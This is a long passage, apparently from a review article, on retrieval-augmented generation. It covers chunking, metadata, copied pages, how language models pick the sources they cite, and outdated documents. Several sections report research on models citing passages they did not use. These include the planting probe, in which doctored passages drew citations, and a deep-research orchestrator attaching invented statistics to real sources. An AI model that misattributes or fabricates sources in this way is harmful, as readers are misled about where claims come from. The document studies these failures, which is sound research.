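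Anthropic estimated that the notes would cost $1.02 per million tokens of documents, assuming that the model provider stores each document between calls. *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) put the cost without that storage at $9.60 to $14.73 for 10,000 documents. At that rate, a million documents would cost roughly $1,000 to $1,500. Time may be a bigger obstacle than cost. The paper's figures imply that a model producing 2,000 tokens a second would need just over two days for a million documents, and one producing 100 tokens a second would need more than six weeks.

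Caspari and colleagues compared eight ways of chunking documents and found that the computationally intensive ones rarely beat the simple ones. Adding only the document's title to each chunk took little computation and did well in many settings.

Late chunking avoids the extra model calls by running the embedding model on the whole document before dividing it into chunks. The program then averages the results for the tokens in each chunk. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) confirmed earlier gains for this method in searches across a collection, but Mangla found that it lowered recall by 11 points in searches within single papers. The method was also often weaker when Caspari and colleagues scored whole documents, so the mixed results can't be fully explained by saying that late chunking helps to find the document but blurs the passages inside it.

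Context that a whole document shares also does little to distinguish its chunks from one another. *Calibrating Document-Local Boundaries for Contextual Chunk Retrieval* (2026) found that a system trained to use document context failed to rank the right chunk first for 6,976 of 19,974 questions (35%).

In some collections, the main problem is that search finds the right document but misses the right passage. *AfriEconQA* (2026), a benchmark built from World Bank reports, tested three search methods, which placed the right report in the top five results for 91% to 96% of questions but the exact passage for only 42% to 50%. Adding a summary to every chunk would fix little there, because the search methods already find the right report for most questions.

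### Cutting where the author cut

Structure-aware chunking keeps sections whole where possible and often labels each chunk with the headings it falls under, such as the law, the chapter and the section number. A program can usually copy these headings from the document without using a model.

Kuehlkamp and colleagues ran the most careful test of this idea. They removed the headings from the text, had a language model infer sections and headings, and kept the average chunk sizes equal. Cutting at section boundaries raised the retrieval score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.041 for Wikipedia and 0.019 for scientific papers. Adding the heading path raised it by a further 0.011 and 0.009, respectively.

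They also tested a placebo, which gave each chunk a heading path from elsewhere, nearly always from another document. These paths had the same format and similar length, but they didn't help on Wikipedia and did slight harm on the papers. The real headings evidently helped because they described the chunk accurately, not merely because they added words.

Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from StrucChunk, which also appends short extracts from any provisions that a section refers to. On LegalBench-RAG, its top eight chunks contained 48% of the relevant text, against 24% for the best baseline. This comparison overstates StrucChunk's advantage, because it seems to have returned nearly four times as much text. That is a rough estimate, made by dividing each system's recall by its precision, which was 2.1% for StrucChunk and 3.9% for the baseline. When the baseline returned about as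 much text as StrucChunk, with its top 32 chunks, its recall was 44%.

Their test on Thai financial law is more informative because it tests the parts of the method separately. Cutting documents at section boundaries put the right section in the top five results for 86% of 3,730 questions, up from 59% with short fixed-size chunks. Adding heading paths and extracts didn't improve results overall, though it helped slightly with sections that refer to others. For 30% of the questions, the relevant section was too long to fit in a fixed-size chunk, so the baseline could not score on them.

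Mangla found that, with the same amount of retrieved text, chunks cut at headings performed better than fixed 512-character windows on both collections, but worse than longer, overlapping fixed windows on software documentation.

The method also depends on reliable parsing. StrucChunk's parser missed six sections of the Indian criminal code, which made them impossible to find. India's civil procedure code caused a different problem because "Rule 1" appears under 51 Orders. Even with heading paths, the right provision was in the top five results for only 26% of questions.

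Some answers are also spread over several sections. *Three Sides of Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of a question about all types of leave, when annual, sick and home leave each have their own section. A system that finds a passage in one section and retrieves the rest of that section will still miss the other two.

A more radical approach gives up document boundaries. *Cross-Document Topic-Aligned Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Stankovic, 2026) uses a language model to merge passages on the same topic from many documents into new text, which the system then indexes. This helps with questions that need several sources, but preparing 847 legal documents took about 756,000 model calls. Each new chunk lists its contributing documents in its metadata, but showing which document supports which sentence takes further work. Merging adds another step at which a model can misstate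 a source.

### Company, year and filters

Metadata such as the company, year and document type are a more direct way to tell near-identical documents apart. *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yousuf, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 25 annual reports by five American technology companies. These reports follow a fixed template and repeat much of their language from year to year.

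With an OpenAI embedding model and no metadata, the top five chunks included a supporting passage for about a third of questions. Adding metadata to the start of each chunk raised this to 55% for general questions and 65% for more detailed ones. The share of questions with at least one chunk from the right report rose from 78% to 83% for general questions and from 75% to 93% for detailed ones. This is a much easier test than document-level mismatch, because a question passes even if the other four chunks come from the wrong report.

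Company and year helped retrieval most. Removing them made it harder to find both the report and the passage, while removing section titles only slightly reduced the chance of finding the passage. Whenever someone corrects the metadata, though, the system must embed the affected chunks again. Yousuf and colleagues reduced this extra computation by embedding the metadata and the text separately and then adding the vectors, with similar accuracy.

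Developers can also use metadata as a filter, to search only Alder's contracts or only filings from 2023. A correct filter removes all the wrong documents, which no summary can guarantee. But if the question uses a company's former name, or the recorded year is wrong, the filter removes the answer and no later step can recover it. Dadopoulos and colleagues tested filtering on financial reports and found that embedding the metadata with the text improved results more than filtering did, although their best system used both.

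These methods help the search, but the model that writes the answer also needs each chunk's source details, such as the title, parties and date. Including them may lower accuracy, since Mangla cites work by Zerhoudi and colleagues in which adding metadata to the answering model's input mostly lowered it. They still seem worth including for a cited answer about one of several near-identical contracts.

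### Copies and namesakes

A copied page can lead a system to credit the wrong publisher even when the text is right. Suppose a news agency sells a report to forty newspapers, and another website reposts it without permission. The copies produce nearly identical chunks with nearly equal scores, so a changed headline or a chunk boundary two sentences earlier can determine which one ranks first. If the system removes duplicates, it may keep the repost and drop the agency's own page.

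The system may credit a news agency's report to the site that republished it, because it takes the publisher's name from the web address. A mirror, which is a full copy of a site at another address, causes the same mistake. The article may credit the agency in its first or last line, and chunking can separate that line from the paragraph the system cites. Checking the system's sentence against the page won't reveal the error, because the page does support the sentence. If the system keeps the duplicates, it can also present three copies of one report as three independent confirmations.

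Direct evidence on how often this happens in retrieval is thin, though the Tow Center for Digital Journalism has tested whether AI search engines credit the right publisher. *Disentangling Paradigm, Identifier, and Decoding in Generative Retrieval* (2026) found that near-duplicates accounted for only about 0.5% to 1.1% of the cases in which a wrong document ranked first. It used a standard research benchmark and systems that generate a document's identifier instead of comparing vectors. That is a poor guide to news, where publishers routinely carry one another's stories. To credit the right one, a system would have to record bylines, agency credits and first publication dates when it collects pages, and group the copies before choosing which to cite. (An outdated version of a page is also a near-copy, but there the error is one of date.)

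When several subjects share a name, the system can retrieve text about the wrong one. *HiKEY* (2026) describes searches in which several unrelated Wikipedia pages mention "Apollo". The shared word dominates the similarity score, so chunks from the wrong page rank highest, and further chunks from that page then reinforce the mistake. To prevent this, HiKEY chooses the document first, using a short description that includes its section headings.

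Choosing the document first can make retrieval worse if that choice is poor. Kuehlkamp and colleagues tried a related method that picked sections, then ranked the chunks inside them. On the scientific papers, the first step kept a section containing the answer only 17% to 20% of the time, and the method did worse than searching all the chunks at once.

People's names are probably harder than "Apollo", because a biography often gives the full name once and then uses a surname or pronoun. A chunk containing "Smith resigned in 2019" could be about many people. Adding the page title helps if the title includes a profession or date of birth, but not if two pages are both called "John Smith". An identifier, such as a company registration number or a researcher's ORCID, can distinguish them in the index. The system must still work out which Smith the user meant, and should ask if the question doesn't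 contain enough information.

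## How a model picks the source it cites

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, including the citation markers. In the basic design, no separate step checks where a fact came from before the model puts a citation number beside it.

### Three routes to a citation

In the simplest case, the model reads a fact in a passage, writes it down and prints that passage's number. This works better when the model can see more of each source. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a small research agent that wrote reports from short extracts. Sources supported 45% of the claims it cited them for when the extracts were 400 characters long, and 58% when they were 1,500. When the agent received the correct sources instead of its own search results, the figures were 37% and 58%, so having the right sources did not make up for seeing too little of them.

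The model can also answer from memory and then cite a passage that seems to agree, which is called post-rationalisation. This always happens in the "generate-then-retrieve" systems that Wallat and colleagues describe, in which the model writes the whole answer without any documents and a search program then finds sources for it. Such citations can't show where the answer came from. A model that writes the answer and its citations together may or may not have used the passages it cites.

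Finally, the model can cite a source from memory, writing out a title, web address or record number that it saw in training. The PubMed number that linked a vaccine claim to an eye study may be an example, although nobody has traced its origin.

### Sources recalled from memory

Models reproduce some parts of a reference much more accurately than others. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 to name five papers on each of 20 computing topics without searching. Of the 100 references, 15 were fully correct, 17 matched no known paper, and 68 matched a real paper but had at least one detail wrong. The model was best at titles and first authors, and much worse at volume and page numbers. References to papers with more than about 1,250 citations tended to be nearly word-perfect, presumably because they appeared so often in the training data.

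The publication years the model gave were no more accurate for famous papers than for obscure ones. Niimi suggests that the model infers the year from when a field was most active. The prompt may be a simpler explanation, since it specified recent papers and included a sample record dated 2023. The model gave the year as 2023 in all four errors that Niimi examines most closely.

One of those errors merged two sources. The computer scientist Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published papers with almost identical titles in 2014 and 2020. GPT-4.1 combined the title of the 2014 paper with the journal of the 2020 one, and added a subtitle that neither paper has.

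To cite a fact from memory, a model must also remember who published it. *EconCausal* (2025) gave 19 models the setting, cause and outcome from a study in economics or finance, and asked them to identify the paper without searching. On average, closed models got the title, an author and the journal all right 22.7% of the time, and open models 0.6%. Recognising the paper was not consistently associated with predicting its finding correctly, so a model may well know a result but not where it came from.

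Models recall sources less accurately on less familiar subjects. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* had GPT-4o write literature reviews on three mental disorders and found that it invented 35 of 176 references. GPT-4o invented only 1 of the 35 references in its general review of depression, but 11 of the 24 in its specialised review of binge eating disorder.

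A wrong record number is more likely than an invented title to cause misattribution. An invented title usually matches no real paper, but PubMed numbers its records roughly in sequence, so a number with one wrong digit will probably belong to another real paper.

### Two pages, one citation

A model can read its sources correctly and still credit one page with facts from two. Suppose a user asks when a company recalled its Model 4 heater, and the search returns these pages:

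- Page 1, a company brochure: "We make the Model 4 at our factory in Porto."
- Page 2, a regulator's notice: "In March 2022, the company recalled every heater made at its Porto factory."

The model answers that the company recalled the Model 4 in March 2022, and cites page 2. The cited notice has the right company and month but does not mention the Model 4. The claim depends on both pages, so page 2 alone does not support it.

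The answer may also be false even though both pages are accurate. If the brochure dates from 2024, and the company only moved production of the Model 4 to Porto in 2023, the recall never covered that heater. Citing both pages would at least let the reader notice the brochure's date.

Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure*, measured how often models leave out a source that the answer needs. They gave 18 models about 20 documents per question, knew in advance which ones contained the evidence, and scored citations only when the answer was correct. When a single document was enough, models with more than about 3 billion parameters cited it at least 95% of the time. On questions that required a chain of two to four Wikipedia paragraphs, GPT-5.2 cited 87% of the necessary paragraphs and Llama-3.1-8B cited 54%.

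Most models cited too few documents, and they were best at citing the one that contained the exact words of the answer. In the heater example, that is the notice, which contains "March 2022". On a set of synthetic news articles, most models cited better when the answer appeared in none of the documents, for example when it was a time span calculated from two dates. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that an exact match makes a model more likely to cite that document and less likely to cite the others.

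### The planting probe

If models choose citations partly by matching words, it should be possible to mislead them by putting the right words in the wrong passage. Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer, Cohere, trained to cite sources. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real users' questions that Wikipedia can answer. The probe has four steps:

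1. The model answers a question from five passages and marks which of them support which words. For the question about *Rocky*, it wrote "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages.
2. The researchers copy the cited words to the end of another passage. In this case, they used an extract about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, which now broke off with "Carl Weathers".
3. The model answers the question again, with the doctored passage among its sources.
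4. If the same words appear in the new answer, the researchers check whether the model now cites the doctored passage for them.

In this case it did. The model named Weathers again, and cited the two original passages and the Nixon extract.

The paper's abstract states that up to 57% of citations "lack faithfulness", but the experiment measured something much narrower. The researchers doctored a relevant but uncited passage for each of 702 questions. The model repeated the original words in 476 of the new answers, and in 273 of those (57%) it cited the doctored passage for them. That is 39% of all 702 attempts. With unrelated passages like the Nixon extract, the rate was 12% (116 of 936).

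These figures don't measure the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The paper's conclusion describes the result more accurately, as up to 57% of such insertions. Command R+ could also cite any number of passages. In the Weathers case, it kept both of its original citations and added a bad one, which is a less serious failure than dropping a good source.

### A reproduction with a control

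In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They told the model to put exactly one citation on each sentence, so a new citation had to replace the old one. They planted four consecutive words from the model's own answer.

In one test, Khan and Bhuyan asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage from his Wikipedia article. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

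A count of such cases can mislead if the model would have cited the doctored passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate at which it does so without the planted words:

Attr = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

On Natural Questions, the model moved its citation to the doctored passage for 52 of 371 claims, or 14.0%. The control rate was 0 of 371, so Attr is 14.0 percentage points. The control rate had to be zero because removing the four words restores the original input exactly, the model always gives the same output for the same input, and the researchers had chosen a passage that the model did not originally cite for that claim.

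The rate was 14.8% and 9.1% on two other sets of questions that draw on Wikipedia, but only 2.9% (25 of 864) on RAGTruth, which uses other web pages and produces longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which of those differences matters. A rate from one set of questions shouldn't be quoted as a fixed property of a model.

The control mattered most when the researchers planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. When they counted a citation to that passage anywhere in the answer, the raw rate was 79% to 90%. The rate was high because they had selected the passage for being cited, which also made the control rate 100%. Attr was therefore negative, at −10 to −21 points.

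Wallat and colleagues also tested passages cited for other reasons and found a rate of 55%. This artefact doesn't account for that figure, because they looked for a new citation on the same words. The table compares the two studies on Natural Questions, using the stricter count for both.

| Where the researchers planted the words | Command R+ | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated passage | 116 of 936 (12%) | 40 of 371 (11%) |
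| A relevant passage that the answer did not cite | 273 of 476 (57%) | 52 of 371 (14%) |
| A passage that the answer cited for something else | 290 of 525 (55%) | 9 of 69 (13%) |

The large gaps in the last two rows don't show that Qwen cites more faithfully, because Command R+ could add citations freely and its percentages leave out answers in which the original words did not reappear.

### Why training on correct answers did not help

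Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. In this training, the model attempts many questions, a program compares each final answer with a reference answer, and the model learns to repeat what earned a reward. On Natural Questions, the citation moved for 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% of the agents' claims, compared with 14.0% for the original model.

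The likely reason is that the reward did not depend on the citations. An agent that found the right answer and put the wrong number after it lost nothing, so training had no reason to change how it chose the number. (Rewarding good citations directly is a separate method.)

The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points, which is about half the rate on Natural Questions, so it could easily have missed a fall from 14% to 11%. The only statistically significant difference was a worse result for one agent, R-Search, which had a rate of 5.9% on RAGTruth, against 2.9% for the original model.

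The test conditions were also unfamiliar to the agents, which had learned to run their own searches but here received five fixed passages and had to use a new citation format. One of them, Search-R1, declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the original model. The result doesn't rule out an improvement when agents search for themselves.

### What a moved citation proves

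The probe doesn't fully support Khan and Bhuyan's conclusion that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on questions about Wikipedia. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the right article both times, and only then chosen a citation number by looking for a passage with matching words. That would explain why it cited the article in the first run and the cartoon in the second. The original citation would then have been faithful, because the answer came from the article it cited.

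A moved citation therefore shows that the model's choice of number can depend on matching words, but not that the original answer came from memory. If the citation doesn't move, the answer may still have come from memory, because a model can recall an answer and then cite the passage that best supports it.

The planted words may also make the passage seem to offer some support for the answer. The cartoon summary is about the Joker, so a reader who reached the broken sentence "Heath Ledger plays the" would naturally complete it with "Joker". The model was told to answer only from the passages, and it might have been following that instruction. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this explanation but did not check by hand how many cases it fits.

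Wallat and colleagues tested whether their doctored passages contained enough to produce the answer. In each of the 273 cases where the model had cited a relevant doctored passage, they gave it that passage alone. They expected it to produce the original words in almost none of these cases, but it did so in 57 (21%), compared with 111 (41%) when it had only the passages it first cited. Some of the 57 may have come from memory, but the planted words may also have acted as a hint.

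The unrelated passages are better evidence, since nobody could take an extract about Nixon's speech as support for a claim about *Rocky*. Qwen cited them nearly as often as relevant passages (11% against 14%), which suggests that it chose sources mostly by matching words. Command R+ cited them far less often than relevant ones (12% against 57%), so the subject of the passage probably mattered too. A more decisive test would put the matching words in a complete sentence that plainly makes a different claim, such as "Heath Ledger plays the piano."

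### Changing the fact instead

Changing the fact in the passages, as Abbas and colleagues did, is a more direct way to find out whether an answer came from memory. The six open models they tested repeated the original value for between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that gave a clear result. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model tested to 13.3% for the largest, which has about 15 billion parameters.

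The four larger models cited passages for 89% to 100% of these claims, about as often as for claims they took from the passages. The researchers had removed the original value everywhere, so those citations misattributed the claims to passages that gave a different value.

At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of each passage but not its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might then give the year as 2029, and a model that took 2016 from the title would seem to be answering from memory. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates of answering from memory.

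The size of the change also mattered. The rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 4.6% when a date was moved by 2 to 5 years to 16.3% when it was moved by 120 to 200 years. Models are evidently more likely to reject a passage when its date is absurd. The rates therefore don't measure how often models rely on memory in ordinary use, when the passage and the memory usually agree.

Models usually used the passage even when they could answer correctly without it. The same Qwen model could give the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passage for 191 of them. But in about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model reported the value in the passage, gave the one it had learned in training, and warned that the source seemed to be wrong.

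### Inside a small model

Experiments that plant words or swap dates only show how a model's output changes. In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (June 2026), van Dort and Heuss looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to see which components affect its citations. They asked it short questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that gave the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant document of the same form. The model was supposed to cite the document only if it was relevant.

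They compared the runs by activation patching. A model computes a set of numbers, called activations, for every token at each of its layers. Patching copies some of these activations from one run into the other and leaves everything else alone. If the model then becomes more inclined to cite, the copied activations probably carry information that affects the decision. Van Dort and Heuss measured this inclination at the end of the answer, as the model's preference for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop. They scored each patch as follows:

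score = (patched − irrelevant) ÷ (relevant − irrelevant)

Suppose the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying one activation into the second run raises that run's preference to 1, the score is (1 + 2) ÷ (4 + 2) = 0.5, which means the activation restored half of the difference.

The main cue seemed to be a name that appeared in both the document and the question. Early layers processed "Uganda" in the document and passed the result on to "Uganda" in the question. Patching the activation at the second "Uganda" was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was worded identically in both runs. Many components in the middle layers then contributed to the citation. Disrupting a single one could remove more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but restoring one typically recovered only 10% to 30%. The last layers shifted the output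 towards the bracket or the full stop.

The activations at the answer itself ("Kampala") were not among the most important, although one would expect them to be if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model may decide whether to cite by a separate process that runs alongside the answering.

The experiment doesn't fully establish this. The irrelevant documents were facts sampled at random, so they presumably named other places or people. If so, any document that mentioned Uganda also gave its capital, and we can't tell whether the model matched the name or found the answer. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not check whether the two processes overlap.

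They did show that the components affect citing, by strengthening or weakening their output:

- Multiplying the output of the components that promote citing by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers.
- Multiplying the output of the components that citing depends on by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 spurious citations, with a small loss of accuracy.
- On 6,808 questions that needed several documents, a factor of 1.2 raised the share of answers that cited all the right documents and no others from 0.001 to 0.024.

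The last result is a more than twentyfold improvement, but the model still failed the test about 98% of the time. There were also only thirteen spurious citations. Across the full set of short questions, strengthening the components increased both correct and spurious citations, so the components seem to affect how readily the model cites more than whether it chooses the right source.

This evidence comes from one small model answering short factual questions, mostly with a single document, so it had to choose whether to cite but seldom which source. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) reports a related pattern in other models of the same general design. After training on dialogues with citations, they put citation markers in suitable places, but their claims did not depend on the cited source, which the researchers tested by removing it.

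### Newer models and longer runs

The planting, swapping and patching studies all used open models from 2024, which are far weaker than those in current products. Newer models cite more completely, as the results for GPT-5.2 show, but that test measured whether they cited the right documents, not whether they used those documents. Patching requires access to a model's internals, but planting words and swapping dates require only its answers, so researchers could run those two tests on current commercial systems.

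Hirsch and colleagues measured where citation errors begin in three open-source deep research systems. In Nvidia's AI-Q, they attributed 84.7% of the errors in final reports to the orchestrator, the model that writes the report from other models' notes. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that the notes did not support. In the rest, the notes supported the statement, but the orchestrator relied on uncited material or left out citations.

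The other two systems failed differently. In MS-Agent, some citations in the final report pointed to the system's own notes instead of to web pages. TrajectoryKit ran a smaller model at every stage, and 95% of its errors were unsupported statements. Its orchestrator repeatedly attached invented but precise statistics to real sources.

The 84.7% figure probably overstates how much the orchestrator was at fault. The tracing program worked backwards from the final report and stopped at the first model it found that had made an error. If a researcher model had distorted a claim and the orchestrator then dropped a citation, the program counted only the orchestrator's error. Hirsch and colleagues also compared each sentence with the notes behind it without altering the notes, so they could not tell whether the orchestrator took a supported claim from the notes or from memory.

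## How genuine documents get attached to the wrong date

A system can quote a real document accurately and still mislead, because what the document says was true only for a time. For example, a 1985 yearbook might name Bonn as the capital of West Germany, but the capital of Germany is now Berlin. Most documents have several dates, but they often lack the one that would show whether they still apply.

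### Six dates for one page

*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of the Wikipedia article on the ice hockey player Jordan Harris. Harris joined the Columbus Blue Jackets in August 2024 and the Boston Bruins in July 2025. Wikipedia keeps every saved version of an article, called a revision, and the one from 30 August 2024 lists Columbus as his team. Suppose a program fetches that revision on 16 July 2025 for a user who wants to know which team Harris plays for that day.

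| Date | What it records | Value for the old revision |
|---|---|---|
| Event | When the thing described happened | August 2024, when Harris joined Columbus |
| Writing | When somebody wrote the statement | 30 August 2024 at the latest |
| Revision | When somebody saved this version of the page | 30 August 2024 |
| Collection | When a program fetched this copy | 16 July 2025 |
| Question | The day that the question is about | 16 July 2025 |
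| Validity period | The span during which the statement holds | August 2024 to July 2025 |

The question date falls outside the validity period, so the old revision does not support the answer "Columbus". Fetching a page does not update it, even though the collection date makes the copy look current. A recent revision date can also mislead, because the editor may have changed one line without checking the rest.

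The question date can differ from the day the user asks. If a user in 2026 asks where Harris was playing on 1 September 2024, the old revision is the right one to cite.

The difficulty is that the validity period has an end, which the editor who typed "Columbus" in August 2024 could not have known. Unlike the Florentine charter's date, none of these dates needs converting from another calendar.

Models also misdate facts that they otherwise get right. In *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked the dates in models' explanations as well as their answers. One model correctly named Sweden's monarch but gave the wrong start date for the reign. A source that only names the monarch would support the name but not the date. On average, models from 2024 or earlier gave a right answer with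 a wrong date 21.7% of the time.

### When an outdated document replaces a correct answer

Developers often add retrieval to a model because its knowledge goes out of date, but the retrieved document may be the outdated one. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested this in *Stale-Document Poisoning* with 317 reversals, cases in which official guidance or rules once supported one answer and now support another. Of these, 87 were in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in online platforms' policies. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, ending four decades in which courts deferred to federal agencies.

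They first asked each model a question without any documents. If it answered correctly, they asked again with one outdated document in the prompt. They call a switch to a wrong answer "stale-document poisoning", although nobody has tampered with the document. The measure is:

P = (questions right alone but wrong with the outdated document) ÷ (questions right alone)

When the prompt gave the document's year but no instruction about how to use it, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 19 of 51 correct answers (37%) and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 16 of 53 (30%). When the prompt told the models to follow the document wherever it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the rates rose to 75% for Qwen and 66% for Llama.

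These four figures come from the medical questions. In the other three fields, the neutral prompt overturned 29% to 44% of Qwen's correct answers but only 15% to 17% of Llama's.

The models followed good evidence just as readily. Given the up-to-date medical document and the same instruction to follow it, they corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had got wrong without a document. So they can use a document well, but they don't reliably detect when one no longer applies.

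GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers (89%). The paper presents this figure with its results for the explicit order and does not list a separate prompt for GPT-5.5. That order was to use the dated documentation and, "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation". In the standard version of that test, the prompt also introduced the outdated text as the "most current retrieved documentation".

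GPT-5.5 very likely received that prompt, which misstated the document's status and included an instruction to prefer it. If so, the 89% is better evidence that GPT-5.5 follows instructions than that it can't judge whether a source is out of date. The rate was much lower outside medicine: 12 of 46 answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy.

Each "document" in these tests was a single sentence containing a year and a recommendation. A full guideline would give a model more information, such as its edition number or the trials it cites, so the rates may not apply to ordinary retrieval.

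Recognising that a source was outdated did not prevent wrong answers either. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but still got 35 of 53 questions wrong when instructed to follow them. The labels were unreliable, though, because it also labelled 39 of the 87 current recommendations as superseded.

The tests researchers use can themselves be outdated. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked at questions whose answers can change, drawn from five popular benchmarks, and found that 24% to 64% of the official answers were out of date by July 2025. One answer key from 2023 still names China as the most populous country, so it would mark "India" as wrong.

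One of the five, BoolQ, supplies a passage with each question. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched present-day facts 2.7 percentage points more often than they matched the old answer key. When the passages were included, its answers matched the old key more often, by 12.2 points.

### Why stating the end of validity works

The poisoning test compares documents that recommend different things. To isolate the effect of time, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old rule stopped applying. They gave each model the same old document and the same two possible answers, and changed only the question date. One date fell while the old rule was in force, the other after it had ended. The measure is:

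G = R(valid) − R(superseded)

R is the share of questions for which the model gives the old answer. A model that always follows the document has a G of 1 − 1 = 0, and a model that always ignores it also has a G of 0. A model that gives the old answer only while the old rule is in force has a G of 1.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
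|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Even the large models hardly changed their answers when the prompt gave only the dates of the document and the question. They were almost perfect once the prompt stated when the old rule ended.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that capable models can apply a validity rule but do not reliably infer it from ordinary dates. This is slightly unfair, because nobody could infer it from those dates alone. A guideline from 2015 may still be in force in 2026. To rule that out, a model has to recall that a later guideline replaced it, and roughly when. If the prompt states when the guideline expires, the model only has to compare two dates.

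Evidence from inside the large models fits this explanation. The researchers copied a model's internal state at the question date from one prompt into the other, using the patching method that van Dort and Heuss applied to citations. This transferred essentially all of the model's preference between the old answer and the new one. Some of the components involved also helped the model make ordinary date comparisons and decide whether a number was above a threshold. The test used only 20 questions per model, all of which the model already handled correctly.

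### Swapping two collection dates

A model may also give weight to a date that should not matter. Oh and colleagues gave models two revisions of each of 595 Wikipedia articles, along with each revision's date and collection date. They asked about a day when both revisions existed, so the newer one held the expected answer. Then they swapped only the two collection dates.

In the Harris example, the question is about 16 July 2025 and the expected answer is Boston. In one prompt, the Boston revision has a collection date of 16 July and the Columbus revision has a collection date of 17 July. The other prompt swaps the two dates. The collection dates have no bearing on where Harris plays.

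Five open-weight models were 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points less accurate when the older revision had the question's date. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted form. For most of the questions they no longer got right, the models gave the outdated answer, such as "Columbus" instead of "Boston".

Several follow-up tests narrow down the cause:

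- On 128 other pages, the prompt told the models not to use collection dates to choose between revisions. They still lost 37.9 to 50.8 points.
- Using the day before the question instead of the day after reduced the loss to between 29.0 and 39.6 points. The models were therefore not simply picking whichever copy the program had collected first.
- With invented companies and people, the loss was 92.2 to 95.7 points, so the effect does not depend on remembered facts.
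- When both collection dates were months after the question, swapping them made no statistically significant difference.

The models seem to treat a collection date on or near the question date as a sign that the revision applies, but the effect is not universal. Oh and colleagues ran the original swap on the same 128 pages with two leading commercial models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and several models that reason before answering.

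| Model and setting | Accuracy when the newer revision has the question's date | Accuracy when the older revision has it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 26.2% | −38.3 |
| Phi-4 | 50.0% | 7.0% | −43.0 |
| Mistral-24B | 64.1% | 16.4% | −47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 73.4% | 20.3% | −53.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, reasoning off | 59.6% | 29.5% | −30.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, reasoning on | 72.1% | 60.9% | −11.1 |
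| Ministral-3-14B, reasoning on | 56.1% | 43.0% | −13.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, reasoning on | 65.2% | 13.5% | −51.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 67.6% | 66.4% | −1.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 66.4% | 65.6% | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, high effort | 74.6% | 74.2% | −0.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, low effort | 71.5% | 69.1% | −2.3 |

The swap made almost no difference to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and none of their changes is clearly distinguishable from zero. Memory doesn't explain this, because without the revisions, at high effort, GPT-6 Astra answered only 21.9% of the questions correctly and Claude Fable 5.1 only 7.8%. The swap's effect was just as small on the questions they had missed.

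On the invented records, both models scored 100% at high effort, whichever revision had the date in the question. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra lost 0.4 points and Claude Fable 5.1 lost 14.1, mostly because some of Claude's answers were longer and failed the exact-match test. Of Claude's 256 answers in the harder condition, 255 included the right name, though 21 of those also included the outdated one.

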